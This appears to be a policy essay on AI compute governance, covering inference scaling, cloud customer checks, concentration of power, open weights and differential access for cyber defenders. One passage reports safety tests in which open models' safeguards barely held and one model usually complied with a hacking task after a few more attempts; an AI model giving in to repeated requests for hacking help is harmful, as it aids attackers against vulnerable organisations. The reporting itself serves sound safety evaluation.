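Someone who wants to attack thousands of companies at once needs far more computing power than a home computer has. If they rent the chips, cloud companies have a chance to notice. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these companies check who their customers are, look for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. But someone who wants help with a single weapon needs only one copy of a model, so limits on large clusters would not stop them. Ord adds that a person with only a few questions can use a lot of compute on each, which may make a weaker model good enough.

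Even large-scale use may become harder to detect, because a company can spread inference across many smaller sites. Rules based on training compute may also miss powerful systems. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more compute on its answers. A rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, even without this effect. Ord suggests that regulators instead test what models can do with plenty of inference compute.

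Counting chips can therefore help governments watch the largest developers and limit large-scale misuse, but it can't keep an old capability out of private hands for long. Sastry and colleagues partly accept this limit, since they recommend excluding small-scale computing from regulation to protect privacy.

### When everyone has the same model

As AI performance depends more on inference compute, people who pay more get better AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord contrasts this with Coca-Cola, which is the same drink for a president and a poor person. If a large AI company and a start-up have the same model, but the company has a hundred times as many chips, the company can run a hundred times as many copies or let each copy think for longer.

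This advantage can grow. If a company's AI does valuable work for less than human labour costs, the company can spend the profit on more chips and run more copies. It can also use inference to improve its models, by letting one reason at length, training a new one to reach the same answers quickly, and repeating the process. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, learned this way. It started with no knowledge of how to play well and within 36 hours was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no laboratory had shown comparable success with language models.

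A company with most of the world's inference compute could also gain political power. It could do more analysis, persuasion and lobbying than any opponent, and a government that relied on its machines might hesitate to regulate it. Giving the government control of the chips might not solve this, because officials could use them against their own opponents. Sastry and colleagues list centralised power among the risks of regulating compute.

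Competition makes such dominance less likely. No AI developer used more than about 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI cut their token prices in 2026 although chips were scarce. Open models matched many of the leaders' results within months. A rival a few months behind can still take customers from a leader that charges too much.

Ord thinks inference scaling could help smaller companies. If more of the cost comes from running models and less from training them, a newcomer has to spend less before it can sell anything. The leading company is also limited by its chips, which can run only 1% as many copies if each copy needs a hundred times more compute. Longer thinking also brings diminishing returns.

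These limits matter less if the leaders stop selling their best models. Competition spreads the benefits of AI only while a company gains more from selling access than from using its chips itself. If copies of a future model could do research worth far more than customers would pay for tokens, a company might keep nearly all of its chips for research, rather than about half, as OpenAI did in 2025. Cheap access to last year's model would then do little to close the gap.

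Outsiders might not notice such a change quickly. Ord warns that companies could make their internal models much more capable without anyone else knowing, because the European Union's compute threshold requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the European market. Token prices could stay low the whole time. The share of compute a company keeps for its own use would be a better warning sign, but most developers don't publish it.

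The 2026 evidence points more to strong competition than to lasting control by one company. But the leading companies still needed customers' money to pay for their chips at the time, so the evidence is a weaker guide to what they would do if their own AI systems became their most valuable users.

### Faster or slower access?

People who want wider access often argue first that it would help defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon support early access for selected defenders, but acknowledge that it delays useful innovations, makes companies' claims hard to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. The first users of Mythos Preview were mostly large American firms. Hospitals, ports and water companies also run critical systems, but many have little money for security.

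Open weights can help researchers and poorer countries in ways that a cheap subscription can't. Researchers can study the model directly, and AISI notes that users can adapt it to their own tasks without depending on its developer. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed why this independence matters to foreign governments.

Some advocates also think the effort put into slowing diffusion would do more good elsewhere. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that as open models improve, strengthening the systems attackers might target matters more than denying attackers compute. It warns that focusing too much on denial could weaken both American security and American companies.

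Supporters of slower diffusion reply that nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. AISI found that built-in safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied after a few more attempts. Pilz and colleagues would therefore give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. Slower release also gives maintainers more time to fix flaws that AI has already found.

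Public compute could widen access without making every model public. A university could study a model on a government supercomputer whose operator knows who is using it and can stop misuse. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing compute in this way, within and between countries, among the possible uses of compute policy. But today's public machines are tiny compared with the leading developers' clusters, and researchers could not use them to study frontier models without open weights or an agreement with a private developer.

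Supporters of nonproliferation and supporters of adaptation often disagree less than they appear to. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, and she also favours short delays. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what models can do, so a society can slow the spread of a capability while preparing for it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long to wait and who should get access first.

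High chip prices are a poor way to settle either question because they favour whoever can pay. A successful criminal group may be able to rent chips that a rural hospital can't afford. The attacker also needs to find only one useful flaw, while the hospital has to protect its whole network. Ee and Kraprayoon recommend "differential access", giving defenders as large an advantage over attackers as possible. OpenAI offers stronger cybersecurity models to defenders who qualify, and Anthropic merged its own programmes into three levels of access in October, as Drew Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

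Making compute cheaper for defenders doesn't rule out delaying publication of the most dangerous model weights. In cybersecurity, a delay of several months could do a lot of good if governments and companies used it to help the slowest organisations patch their systems. The case for waiting longer is stronger in biology, where an attack could kill many people and defences may take years.
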